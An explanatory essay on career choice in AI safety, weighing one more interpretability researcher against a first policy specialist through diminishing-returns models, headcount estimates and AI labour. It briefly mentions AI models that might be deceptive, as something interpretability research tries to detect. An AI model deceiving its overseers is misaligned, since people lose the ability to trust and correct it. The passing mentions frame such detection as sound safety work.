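# Diminishing returns to additional researchers: one more interpretability researcher or the first policy specialist?

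## Marginal value and why crowding might matter

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. It includes technical research on AI models, work on the laws that govern them, and explaining the risks to people outside the field. Many people who want to enter could do more than one of these jobs. For example, someone with a technical degree and an interest in government might be offered both a research post in interpretability, a subfield that already employs hundreds of people, and a post as the first AI specialist in a legislator's office. Common advice favours the legislator's office, on the grounds that a first specialist there would add a lot, while one more researcher would add little to a crowded subfield.

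*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability as the effort to understand what AI models learn and why they behave as they do, rather than only observing their outputs. Developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, so researchers examine the numbers inside a trained model, look for patterns that correspond to concepts such as deception, and alter those patterns to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

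Policy specialists work on laws, rules and government decisions. For example, one might read a draft bill on testing AI models and tell a legislator which tests a company could actually run. Communicators (journalists, video makers, campaigners) try to change what the public or decision-makers know and do about AI risks.

The advice to avoid crowded fields comes from a more general rule, which is to favour problems that are large in scale and neglected. *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, sets out this rule and recommends the same steps for comparing projects within an area the reader has already chosen. Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that interpretability probably attracts more than its share of safety researchers, partly because the puzzle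 is so appealing. But he also thought that many people in AI safety give too much weight to neglectedness and wrongly treat workers as interchangeable between subfields.

### Total, average and marginal value

The marginal value of a job is the extra good done by adding one more worker, given everyone already there. Average value is the total good a field does divided by its number of workers. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Thinking at the margin* gives an example in which 1,000 people have each produced 10 units of value and the next person would produce 5. A newcomer who judged the field by its average would expect to do twice as much good as they actually would.

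The gap can be much wider than that. Suppose the first worker in a field does 100 units of good and every doubling of the workforce adds another 100.

| Workers | Total value | Average value | Marginal value of the next worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 | 400 | 50 | 17 |
| 64 | 700 | 10.9 | 2.2 |
| 512 | 1,000 | 1.95 | 0.28 |

Every recruit does some good, so the field's total rises from row to row. But worker number 513 adds only about a seventh as much as the average worker.

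A second, smaller field follows the same rule with 2.5 units in place of 100 and has 8 workers. Its total is 10 units, an average of 1.25 per worker. The large field does a hundred times as much good in total and more per worker, but the next worker would do about one and a half times as much good in the small field (0.42 units against 0.28). *EA Concept*, an introductory page on the same idea, uses the example of water and diamonds. Without water everyone would die, so its average value is enormous, but in a rich country another gallon is worth very little. Someone can therefore believe that interpretability matters more than any other work in AI safety, and should have the most people, without believing that the next person should join it.

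### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Nobody can observe marginal value directly in a field like these. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits it into three quantities that are supposed to be easier to estimate:

- importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in work
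- neglectedness = percentage increase in work ÷ extra worker

(80,000 Hours calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability".) Multiply them and the middle terms cancel, leaving good done per extra worker. In a field of N workers, one more person raises the amount of work by a fraction 1/N, so the formula becomes

marginal value = importance × tractability ÷ N.

In a simple example, solving a problem completely is worth 10,000 units, a 1 percent increase in work solves 0.1 percent of it, and 200 people work on it. One more person increases the work by 0.5 percent, which solves 0.05 percent of the problem and is worth 5 units. If only 20 people worked on it, one more would increase the work by 5 percent, which would be worth 50 units, ten times as much.

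The formula is true by definition and would hold however returns behaved, so it can't show that crowding lowers marginal value. An equation about desks would be equally true, since good done per desk multiplied by desks per extra worker also equals good done per extra worker. The fall from 50 units to 5 came entirely from the assumption that a 1 percent increase in work solves the same share of the problem whether 20 people or 200 are already working on it.

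For some problems that assumption is plainly false. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers the example of a huge pile of trash in a backyard. Each person hired to haul it away removes about the same amount. With 20 haulers, a 1 percent increase in work is a fifth of a person; with 200 it is two people, who clear ten times as much. Tractability, on the definition above, is therefore ten times higher for the larger crew, which exactly offsets the lower neglectedness. The head count drops out, and the next hauler is worth the same in both crews. (A reader objected that only so many trucks fit in a backyard, which is fair, and is how diminishing returns usually begin.)

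The identity also fails for the *first* specialist in an office, because 1/N is undefined when N is zero and no percentage increase can turn zero people into one. 80,000 Hours partly addresses this by cautiously assuming that at least $1 million already goes towards any problem, unless a comprehensive search has shown otherwise. For the policy job, an earlier difficulty is choosing what to count. An applicant who divides the importance of AI policy as a whole by the number of AI specialists in one office has mixed two problems and will get an absurdly large answer. Either N should include everyone who works on AI policy, or importance should cover only what this one office can influence. 80,000 Hours asks for the same definition in both places and warns that a motivated person could make a problem look more or less pressing by redrawing its boundaries.

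### The returns exponent

How much a crowd matters depends on how quickly marginal value falls as a field grows. A convenient way to write this is

marginal value = k ÷ N^e,

where k stands for everything about the field other than its size, and e is the returns exponent. If e is 0, crowding has no effect, as with the haulers. If e is 1, returns are logarithmic: each doubling of the workforce adds the same amount of good, as in the table of 512 workers above. An exponent of 0.5 lies between them and describes a field whose total output grows with the square root of N. The effect on two fields that differ only in size is easy to work out.

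| Returns exponent | Advantage of the smaller field if it has 10 times fewer workers | If it has 100 times fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |

These differences are large enough to reverse a decision. Suppose interpretability had ten times as many workers as AI policy, and our applicant, a much better researcher than adviser, would be worth four times as much in interpretability if the two fields were the same size. With an exponent of 0.5, the applicant should take the research post, because the fourfold advantage is larger than the 3.2-fold penalty for crowding. With an exponent of 1 and the same talents and head counts, the penalty is tenfold, and the applicant would be worth 2.5 times as much in the policy post.

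Substituting k ÷ N^e into the identity makes tractability proportional to N^(1−e), which stays the same as a field grows only if e is 1. If e is 0.5, a field ten times the size has 3.2 times the tractability, and each doubling solves about 1.4 times as much of the problem as the doubling before it. Comparing a large and a small field by dividing by N, while treating their tractability as equal, therefore assumes logarithmic returns. 80,000 Hours makes this assumption deliberately. It considers logarithmic returns the most likely pattern for problem areas, mainly because people take the best opportunities first.

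### Tractability as a function of crowdedness

One way to avoid this problem is to drop the percentages and define tractability as the share of the problem solved by one more worker, which can vary with the number of workers already there. Marginal value is then importance times tractability at the present level of crowdedness. The number of workers, N, is no longer a separate factor in the product. It determines the position on a curve that may fall steeply, fall gently, stay flat or even rise for a while. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* mentions this version as the general case, of which logarithmic returns are one example.

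This formulation assumes less than the 1/N version, which fixes the shape of the curve so that people can compare fields by head count. On a falling curve, adding workers to a field lowers its marginal value. But crowdedness alone can't show which of two fields has the higher marginal value, because they may have different curves, and the larger field may be further along a much higher one. Comparing them requires knowing the shape of each curve, which nobody has measured for interpretability or AI policy.

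### The hundredfold argument

*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* tries to rescue the simpler method by arguing that tractability cannot differ very much between problems, so that ignorance of it does limited damage. The argument takes logarithmic returns as given and starts from a baseline problem, of which one doubling of the work would solve 10 percent in expectation. (For an all-or-nothing problem, read this as a 10 percent chance of solving it.)

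If a problem is ten times less tractable than the baseline, one doubling of effort solves 1 percent of it, so solving 10 percent takes ten doublings, or roughly a thousand times the original effort. Few solvable problems seem that hard. The post suggests that with a thousand times the resources, humanity would have far better than a 10 percent chance of starting a colony on Mars or of settling the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would be solved by a single doubling, and few important, neglected problems are that tractable. Most candidates should therefore lie between 1 percent and 100 percent per doubling, a hundredfold range.

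80,000 Hours allows for more variation in tractability. Its scoring table runs from 0.01 percent to 100 percent per doubling, although the examples in *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, which announced the definition, span only a hundredfold range, from 1 percent where progress is slow to between 10 and 100 percent where it is easy. The table for crowdedness runs from one full-time worker to a million. If tractability varies by a factor of a hundred and crowdedness by a factor of a million, head counts will account for much of the difference in how problems rank.

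The post lists exceptions: returns may depart sharply from the logarithmic pattern, as with the trash; the problem may be impossible; or there may be no plan of attack. The mathematician Richard Hamming gave this last reason for nobody at Bell Labs working on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, however great the reward for success. It may also apply to AI safety. One reader cited a statement by Rob Bensinger that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, saw no promising angle of attack on the core problem.

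Another reader described logarithmic returns as "essentially an ignorance prior", a reasonable guess for someone who knows nothing about a problem's structure, to be given up as soon as they learn something. A separate exchange concerned whether a high-school student who has spent 100 hours on a mathematics problem without success has at least a 1 percent chance of solving it in the next 100. On the post's view, the student probably does, because some trick might turn up. The opposing reader thought a lower figure was reasonable for a student who had already tried every available tool, since failure so far is evidence that the problem is hard. The disagreement is about whether a field keeps finding new tools, and the answer could differ between interpretability and policy.

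A reader also asked whether the argument assumes its conclusion. The reply was that it assumes tractability changes little with neglectedness, and derives the narrow, hundredfold range from that. This is a fair defence of the derivation, but it means nobody can cite the range as evidence that dividing by N is safe, because the argument already assumes that it is.

The argument also fits this choice poorly because it is about problems, while interpretability and policy advice are approaches to a problem they largely share. Unlimited effort on one approach may solve only part of that problem. Nanda told Wiblin that neither interpretability nor any other area of safety research should be expected to show with confidence that a model is not deceptive. Interpretability research also cannot pass laws. If an approach can solve only a small part of a problem, each doubling of effort on it can solve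 far less than 1 percent of the whole, even when the problem is fully solvable.

Even if the share of a problem solved by doubling the work on it varies only a hundredfold between problems, that is enough to cancel the advantage of a less crowded field. Suppose again that interpretability has ten times as many workers as AI policy and that returns are logarithmic in both, which gives policy a tenfold advantage. If doubling interpretability research would solve 10 percent of the problem and doubling policy work would solve 1 percent, the advantage disappears, and both figures fall well within that range. 80,000 Hours scores problems on a scale where every two points represent a factor of ten, and it treats a gap of three points or less, about a factor of thirty, as a close call. A tenfold difference in the number of workers is worth two points, so on its own it would leave the comparison a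 close call.

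## How many people work on interpretability and on AI policy

The most detailed public head count, from September 2025, lists about 122 people working on interpretability and 489 on AI policy, advocacy and other non-technical safety work, or about four times as many. Interpretability does not have ten times as many workers as AI policy, but both figures are uncertain, and other reasonable ways of counting make policy look like the smaller field.

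### The 2025 count

The compiler of the count found AI safety organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then visited each one's website and estimated how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on safety there. One FTE is one person's full-time work, or the same amount split among part-timers. The compiler also drew on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, but described the final numbers as intuitive guesses. The technical list came to 645 FTEs at 70 organisations, 620 of them at organisations that were still active. This list includes one group, Apart Research, twice by mistake. The non-technical list came to 489 FTEs at 45 organisations. Of these, 223 were at organisations labelled "governance" and 79 at organisations labelled "advocacy", with the rest mostly at research institutes.

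The figure of 122 for interpretability is the sum of the numbers for the ten organisations with that label in the table, not the compiler's own total. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accounts for 40 of the 122, and Goodfire, an interpretability company, for 29, so a wrong guess about either would change the total a good deal.

The table also gives each technical organisation only one label. It puts all 30 of Google DeepMind's safety staff under "miscellaneous", so the 122 leaves out Neel Nanda's interpretability team. It counts all 40 people at Anthropic as interpretability researchers, although Anthropic also does other safety research. Introducing his 2025 interview with Nanda, Wiblin wrote that the field had grown from a handful of researchers to "hundreds" in five years.

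Staff at the listed organisations disputed some of the numbers. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university research group, estimated its technical staff at 18, where the table has 10. The researcher thought a larger problem was that the count left out everyone who works on safety outside self-described safety organisations, such as university researchers and staff at Chinese institutes. The policy figures are probably too high. The table credits the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a broad research institute, with 25 FTEs, but a staff member guessed that only about a quarter of its work was relevant to governing very advanced AI, and expected similar overcounting at other broad institutes. Both corrections narrow the fourfold gap between policy and interpretability. If the true figures were 250 for interpretability and 350 for policy, for example, policy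 would have only 1.4 times as many people.

No full head count for 2026 seems to exist, but a 2026 classification of conference papers gives some idea of how many researchers the 2025 list missed. An AI model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers that the three leading machine-learning conferences had accepted since 2019, and classed 2,328 of them as AI safety. Interpretability was the largest topic, with 657. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text was available, only 150 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. The rest, about five-sixths, came from researchers whom a list of safety organisations would mostly leave out. Many of them may have spent a few months on one safety paper between other projects, so they would add fewer FTEs than names. Even so, 122 looks more like a floor than a best guess. (The same classification found only 26 papers on policy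 and governance, but policy specialists have little reason to publish at machine-learning conferences.)

Definitions affect the counts as much as missing names do. *PSA*, a forum post from June 2026, argued that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI, meaning getting AI that is far more capable than humans to follow human values or instructions. It classed most other safety work, including policy and tests of what models can do, as indirect. A commenter who included interpretability and methods for supervising models thought that a few hundred people did "direct alignment work". The disagreement was mostly about which jobs to include. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, suggested in March that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would also mean a few hundred people.

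### Policy workers in the United States

A separate count from 2025 covers only people working on AI governance in the United States and divides them by type of work. Its compiler, who ran an advocacy organisation, went through websites and LinkedIn profiles and sorted people by job title. People with titles such as "researcher", "fellow" or "policy analyst" counted as researchers, and those in government relations, communications or engagement counted as advocates, meaning policy specialists whose main work is persuading decision-makers or the public. The compiler estimated how managers' teams divided between the two groups and split support staff in proportion. The result was 202.5 FTE researchers and 55.75 FTE advocates.

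Job titles are a rough guide, since some researchers also brief officials. To allow for this, the compiler supposed that researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and are half as effective per hour as full-time advocates. That gave roughly 180 researchers and 65 advocates, still almost three to one. (The compiler wanted more people to move from research into advocacy, on the grounds that support staff should not outnumber the people they support.)

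The exclusions matter more for our applicant. The US count excludes government employees because they are not supposed to advocate particular policies, so an AI specialist on a legislator's staff would not be counted. It also excludes the ten people at the compiler's organisation, who expected to lose their funding, and anyone who thinks that AI companies should face no regulation or coordination. The September count, by contrast, includes 50 FTEs at the European AI Office and 25 in governance at the UK's AI Security Institute.

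A few organisations appear in both sources, so their estimates can be compared. The September count lists 40 FTEs at the Centre for the Governance of AI, while the source for the US count lists 32 in research. For the Center on Long-Term Risk, the figures are 5 and 12. Errors of a factor of two for a single organisation are apparently normal.

The advocate figure is probably out of date too. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported in October that political action committees (PACs), which raise and spend money to influence elections, had become a major funding force for AI safety before the US midterms. Donations don't measure staff numbers, but a cause that attracts that much money probably now has more than 56 full-time advocates.

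### The boundary of the field

If interpretability and policy are equally important and tractable, and returns are logarithmic, then marginal value is proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of people in the field. The comparison then depends entirely on who is counted. The table shows the value of the next policy worker as a multiple of the value of the next interpretability researcher. The last column uses 300 instead of 122, as one reading of "hundreds".

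| Policy workers included in N | N | Relative value if interpretability has 122 people | If it has 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal lobbyists who reported working on AI issues in 2025 | 3,570 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| All non-technical AI safety workers | 489 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Those at "governance" organisations | 223 | 0.55 | 1.3 |
| Those at "advocacy" organisations | 79 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| US advocates | 56 | 2.2 | 5.4 |
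| One office or topic with five specialists | 5 | 24 | 60 |

In the third column, the value of the next policy worker ranges from one-thirtieth to 24 times that of the next interpretability researcher.

The lobbyist figure is one of the harder rows to defend. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) searched US lobbying disclosures for mentions of artificial intelligence, data centres or autonomous vehicles. A lobbyist who reported one of these subjects once in 2025, among many others, counted as one of the 3,570. Companies and trade groups were the clients in 82 percent of lobbyist-client pairings. These lobbyists do work on AI policy in the ordinary sense, but N in the formula stands for work towards the same goal. Someone trying to defeat a bill on testing AI models doesn't use up the opportunities of someone trying to pass it. The opponent may make the bill harder to pass, which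 lowers tractability, or make a knowledgeable supporter more useful, but neither effect works through diminishing returns.

The bottom row still uses the importance of AI policy as a whole, which is too much for one office. The correction is simple enough to work out. Suppose a field has N workers and importance I, and one office within it employs n of the workers and accounts for a share s of the importance. If the office and the field as a whole are equally tractable, then

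- value of the next worker in the field as a whole ∝ I ÷ N
- value of the next worker in the office ∝ sI ÷ n

(The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".) Dividing the second line by the first gives s ÷ (n/N), the office's share of the importance divided by its share of the workers. An office with 5 of the 489 non-technical workers has about 1 percent of them. If it also accounts for about 1 percent of what matters in AI policy, its next specialist is worth the same as the next worker in AI policy generally, and the 24-fold advantage over interpretability becomes a fourfold disadvantage again. The figure of 24 would be right only if that one office accounted for everything that matters in AI policy.

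By the same algebra, with 122 interpretability researchers, the office post is the better choice if s ÷ 5 is greater than 1 ÷ 122, so the office must account for more than about 4 percent of the importance of AI policy. A committee that drafts the main national law on AI might well meet that threshold, but the office of a legislator who sits on no relevant committee almost certainly wouldn't. The applicant can estimate the share very roughly by asking how many of the important decisions the office could change.

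Some areas of interpretability are also small. Two of the ten organisations counted in the 122 have only two FTEs each, and a research question with five people working on it is as uncrowded as an office with five specialists.

It makes sense to count the people who would otherwise take the opportunities open to the newcomer. For interpretability, that means nearly everyone in the world who does similar research, because a method published in London is available in California the next day. Advising governments is more local, because an adviser in Brussels can't easily brief a committee in Washington, and some government posts require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree. Policy research falls in between, since one good paper on how to test AI models may be useful to several governments. A policy adviser's N can therefore be much smaller than an interpretability researcher's,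 even if the two fields employ the same number of people. But the adviser's influence is usually local too, and s has to reflect that.

### In what sense a first specialist still exists

Nobody can now be the first AI policy specialist in Washington, London, Brussels or Beijing, but someone could still be the first in a particular office or on a narrow issue. The September 2025 list includes AI Lab Watch, a watchdog founded in 2024 with one FTE, and one organisation labelled "whistleblower support", the AI Whistleblower Initiative, with five FTEs. By the calculation above, a sixth specialist in whistleblower support would be worth more than another interpretability researcher if protecting whistleblowers at AI companies accounts for over 4 percent of what matters in AI policy. Reasonable people could disagree about whether it does, but the belief isn't absurd.

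Whether a country has any AI policy specialists is harder to judge. The list has no organisation from India or Brazil, but its compiler also missed Chinese institutes, and a web search is most likely to miss people in the countries that appear to have none. Anyone hoping to be a country's first AI policy specialist would learn more from calling the relevant ministry.

The first AI specialist in a legislator's office may also not be the first person to talk to the office about AI. According to Tanglis and O'Grady, more than a quarter of US federal lobbyists worked on AI issues in 2025, so an office without its own specialist is probably already hearing about AI, mostly from companies. The office lacks someone working for it who can check what the lobbyists say.

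Some people already working on an issue do not appear in the obvious records. Tanglis and O'Grady describe former members of the US energy regulator, FERC, who now work for firms with ties to the data-centre industry. One former chairman's consulting firm represents data-centre companies in the stakeholder process of a regional electricity market. Lobbying data do not cover that process, so someone relying on them could easily conclude that nobody was working there.

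Such openings can also fill quickly. The number of US federal lobbyists who mentioned data centres in their disclosures rose from 68 in 2022 to about 400 by 2025.

### Crowding when the work takes effect

The number of FTEs in technical AI safety grew by about 21 percent a year between 2010 and 2025, according to a curve fitted by the compiler of the September count. At that rate, the number doubles every 3.6 years. Someone who needs three years of training before doing useful interpretability research should therefore compare fields as they will be in three years. If interpretability grows as fast as technical safety in general, it will go from 122 people to 216 in that time. The marginal value of the next researcher will then have fallen by 44 percent under logarithmic returns, or by 25 percent with a returns exponent of 0.5.

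The estimated growth rate may well be too low, because the compiler assumed that every organisation had always had its present number of safety staff. Google DeepMind's 30 are therefore counted in every year from 2010, when the company was founded, which inflates the early totals and makes growth look slower. Conference papers suggest much faster growth, with 370 safety papers in 2024 and 744 in 2025, although some of those will be by machine learning researchers who changed topic.

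Policy seems to have grown even faster. The same compiler estimated that 300 people worked on technical safety and 100 on the non-technical side in 2022. The rounded figures for 2025 were 600 and 500. Someone who chose policy in 2022 because it had a third as many people as technical safety, and then spent three years qualifying, would have found that it now had five-sixths as many. Part of this change may come from a more thorough search in 2025, so the real shift was probably smaller. One version of the 2025 analysis gives the non-technical side an annual growth rate of about 30 percent. If that continued for three years while interpretability grew at 21 percent, policy would go from having four times as many people as interpretability to five times as many.

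According to a forecast in a 2026 survey of AI safety hiring, 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete research fellowships in the field that year, at least three times the number of technical FTEs in the 2025 count. The survey's guess for policy fellowships was a few hundred. Not all of these people will find jobs, since organisations lack senior researchers to supervise them, and a fellow who leaves the field adds nothing to N. But a beginner entering interpretability through a fellowship can expect many competitors for the same posts, even if the number of working researchers grows slowly.

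### AI systems as additional workers

Head counts leave out the work done by AI, which is a growing share of the labour. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposed tracking the share of AI research and development that AI performs. Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person only supervised.

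Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26 percent of the company's internal AI research and development, based on a sample of about 15,000 tasks from internal records, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude rated its own part in the tasks, and classed itself as at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work but fully autonomous in none of it. The figures cover AI development at one company, with no separate estimate for interpretability.

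If Claude completely took over 26 percent of people's work, they would finish only about 1.35 times as fast, because the other 74 percent would still take as long. Help with the remaining tasks would increase that speedup. Anthropic believed in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

The effect on a newcomer depends on whether the AI labour needs people to direct it. AI systems that could choose and finish projects alone would add to the number of workers. If they did as much interpretability research as the 122 people already there, N would in effect be 244. The next human researcher's marginal value would halve under logarithmic returns, or fall by 29 percent with an exponent of 0.5.

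AI that makes each person more productive has a more surprising effect. Suppose it multiplies everyone's output by a. The field now does as much work as aN people did before, so each unit of work is worth less. But the newcomer also does a units of work where they would once have done one. Their marginal value becomes

a × k ÷ (aN)^e = a^(1−e) × k ÷ N^e.

When e is 1, a drops out of the formula because the newcomer's higher output exactly offsets the extra crowding. When e is 0.5 and AI doubles everyone's output, the newcomer is worth 1.4 times as much as before. This kind of AI labour lowers a newcomer's value only if e is greater than 1 or the newcomer gains less from the tools than everyone else. Under logarithmic returns, if AI doubled everyone else's output but did nothing for the newcomer's, the newcomer would be worth half as much as before.

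AI can also take over one part of a job and leave the rest to people. For example, a research project might need 30 days of coding and running experiments, and 10 days of choosing the question and judging the results. If AI takes over the first part at negligible cost, a recruit with good judgement can finish four projects in 40 days instead of one, while a recruit who can only code adds none. The N that matters for each recruit is the amount of labour, human or AI, that can do the same part of the work.

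Skill at designing experiments may not stay scarce for long. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark by Jaffe and Sherburn, gave eight research problems to AI models and 24 expert researchers. A separate AI wrote the code, so the benchmark tested only how well they chose experiments and drew conclusions. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat the experts' baseline with the same budget of computing time. Across 20 models, the efficiency with which they use experiments had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal Anthropic test in which Claude tried to pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Its score rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026.

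*TasteVal* did not test whether models can choose which problem to work on, and the progress it recorded came from fairly shallow optimisation of existing methods, not new ideas. Its tasks were also easy to check, whereas in interpretability it can be hard to know whether an explanation of a model's behaviour is correct. A new interpretability researcher who plans to run well-defined experiments should expect AI to compete for that work soon. There is much less evidence that AI will soon compete with someone who is good at finding questions worth asking, or at noticing that a convincing result is wrong.

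AI can also do some policy and communication work, but not all of it. Hackenburg and colleagues found in June 2026 that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. AI can therefore compete cheaply with someone whose job would be to persuade strangers one conversation at a time, and opponents of AI regulation can use it too. A legislator's adviser can use AI to read a long bill in minutes, but the office still needs a person to attend the negotiations and answer for the advice.

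## Easier problems are solved first

So far, the case for logarithmic returns has rested mainly on the idea that people take the best opportunities first. Owen Cotton-Barratt turned this idea into a model in essays for the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford group that studied how to choose between causes. He starts with a single problem and then extends the model to a whole field.

### One problem of unknown difficulty

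Someone proofreading 100,000 words can estimate how long it will take by timing a few pages and multiplying. That doesn't work for a one-off problem unlike any that people have solved before, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing a precise description of human values. An estimate of the work required could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Some political campaigns are also problems of this kind.

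The model gives each such problem a difficulty, D. Once people have put in D units of work the problem is completely solved, and before that they have gained nothing. Nobody knows D in advance. Cotton-Barratt suggests a rough test for this kind of ignorance: no tenfold range, such as 100 to 1,000 researcher-years, has more than about a 30 percent chance of containing D. A simple way to represent it is to spread the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, so that D is as likely to lie between 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000. If x is the lowest plausible difficulty and y the highest, the chance that z units of work will be enough is

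chance of success = ln(z ÷ x) ÷ ln(y ÷ x).

Suppose a problem in interpretability could take anywhere from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, with each order of magnitude equally likely. Going from 100 researcher-years to 200 adds 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 also adds 7.5 points, but takes ten times as much work. One extra researcher-year therefore adds about 0.11 percentage points when the total is 100, and 0.011 when it is 1,000. Within this range, the gain from one more researcher-year is inversely proportional to the total already spent.

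Those are forecasts made before anyone starts. After 1,000 researcher-years without success, D must be above 1,000, which makes each of the remaining possibilities more likely. The chance of success from one more researcher-year is then 0.022 percent, compared with 0.14 percent after 100 unsuccessful researcher-years, so it falls by a factor of 6.7 instead of ten. The exact 1/z rule holds again if the problem's difficulty has no upper limit and follows a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of very large values.

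An even spread of probability is never exactly right. If a problem includes 1,000 researcher-years of unavoidable routine work, the first 500 cannot solve it. If a slow, repetitive method is sure to work after 100,000 researcher-years, much of the probability belongs at that figure. Some problems are also impossible to solve with any amount of work.

### A field of many problems

Returns on a single problem are logarithmic only in expectation, because the work actually yields nothing for a long time and then its full value when the problem is solved. For a field with many problems, Cotton-Barratt argues that actual output should be roughly logarithmic too. Cotton-Barratt assumes that difficulties vary fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are worth the same on average as easier ones, and that no single discovery dwarfs the rest.

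In a hypothetical field, ten problems take about one researcher-year each, ten take about 10, ten take about 100 and ten take about 1,000. Solving each problem is worth one unit of good, and researchers solve the easiest first.

| Difficulty of each problem (researcher-years) | Work done by the end of the group | Total value | Value per researcher-year within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
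| 10 | 110 | 20 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 1,110 | 30 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 11,110 | 40 | 0.001 |

Every tenfold increase in total work adds about ten units of benefit, so returns are logarithmic. In general, when researchers have reached problems of difficulty D, most of their work so far has gone into problems nearly that hard, so their total work, R, is roughly proportional to D. The next problem takes D units of work and brings the average benefit, b. The marginal value of work is therefore b ÷ D, which is proportional to 1/R.

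R in this result is all the work done since the field began, and N is the number of people working now. In a field that has always grown at the same percentage rate, R is proportional to N, so marginal value is also proportional to 1/N.

### Does the order of work matter?

Researchers don't know exactly how hard each problem is, so they can't work strictly from easiest to hardest. Cotton-Barratt compares three cases. Researchers who knew everything would start with the problem that had the highest ratio of benefit to cost, those who knew only the difficulties would start with the easiest, and those who knew nothing might put equal effort into every problem in parallel. Real researchers have partial knowledge, so their results should fall between the first and third cases.

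If researchers start with the problems that have the highest ratio of benefit to difficulty, returns are also logarithmic by the same argument, as long as benefits vary less than difficulties do. The ratios then span several orders of magnitude, as the difficulties do, with a similar amount of benefit available in each.

Working in parallel is a little different. The easy problems still fall first, but by then people have already put some work into the hard ones. To see how much this matters, Cotton-Barratt simulated 100 equally valuable problems, the first with a difficulty of 1 and each of the others 1.05 times as hard as the one before. The hardest has a difficulty of 125. Parallel work solves 16 of them after 200 units of effort, 58 after 1,000 and 81 after 2,000. The table shows how far the marginal return falls between those points. The easiest-first column comes from applying that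 order to the same list. (Taking the best ratio first would give identical figures, because all the problems are worth the same.)

| Total effort | Fall under the logarithmic rule | Easiest first | All in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 200 to 1,000 | 5 times | 4.6 times | about 4 times |
| From 1,000 to 2,000 | 2 times | 2 times | 1.4 times |

Under parallel work, the marginal return after 1,000 units is about a quarter of what it was after 200, compared with a fifth under the logarithmic rule. This corresponds to a returns exponent of about 0.86. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, the exponent is only about 0.5, because few problems are left and everyone concentrates on them, finishing them sooner. With 200 problems on the list instead of 100, the marginal return falls by a factor of 1.9 over that range, close to the factor of 2 under the logarithmic rule.

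Cotton-Barratt suspects that this slower decline is mostly an artefact. In most fields the number of open questions grows as people work, so researchers don't end up concentrated on a shrinking list. One possible exception is the classification of finite simple groups, a mathematical project with a definite end. Interpretability seems unlikely to be another, since developers keep releasing new models to study.

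### Where the model breaks down

The logarithmic rule is least reliable at the very start of a field, which makes it a poor guide for comparing a crowded field with an almost empty one. In the list of 100 problems, the easiest have difficulties of 1, 1.05, 1.10 and so on. If researchers solve the easiest first, the marginal return falls by only about 16 percent between 1 unit of total effort and 5, while the rule predicts a fall of 80 percent. A field that has had one researcher-year of work may therefore offer newcomers hardly more than a similar field that has had five, and dividing by N would exaggerate its advantage. The rule also fails at the end of a field, when researchers solve the last problem and returns drop to zero.

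If one discovery is worth far more than the others, output jumps when it arrives and is nearly flat before and after. This may well be true of interpretability, if most of its value would come from one dependable test for deception. In that case, Cotton-Barratt recommends going back to the single-problem model. The expected return still falls roughly as 1/z, but z should include only the work on that discovery, which could be a small part of the field's work.

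Solving one problem can also make others easier. For example, a tool that reliably located concepts inside a trained model might turn a 100-year problem into a one-year problem. Researchers would then have a new supply of easy problems, and the marginal return could rise even as the field grew.

The returns exponent also depends heavily on the assumption that benefits are unrelated to difficulty. Suppose instead that the benefit of solving a problem of difficulty D is proportional to D^c. By the same derivation as before, marginal value is then proportional to D^c ÷ D, and the returns exponent is 1 − c. If problems that are ten times as hard are worth about three times as much, c and the exponent are both 0.5. If easy breakthroughs tend to be the most valuable, c is negative and crowding matters more than the logarithmic rule implies.

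The forum post *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* derives the returns exponent from the supply of opportunities. It ranks opportunities by the good they do per unit of cost and assumes that people take the best first. If the amount of work available at or above a standard q is proportional to q^(−a), the returns exponent is 1/a. If halving q doubles the amount of work available, a is 1 and returns are logarithmic. If halving q quadruples it, a is 2 and the exponent is 0.5.

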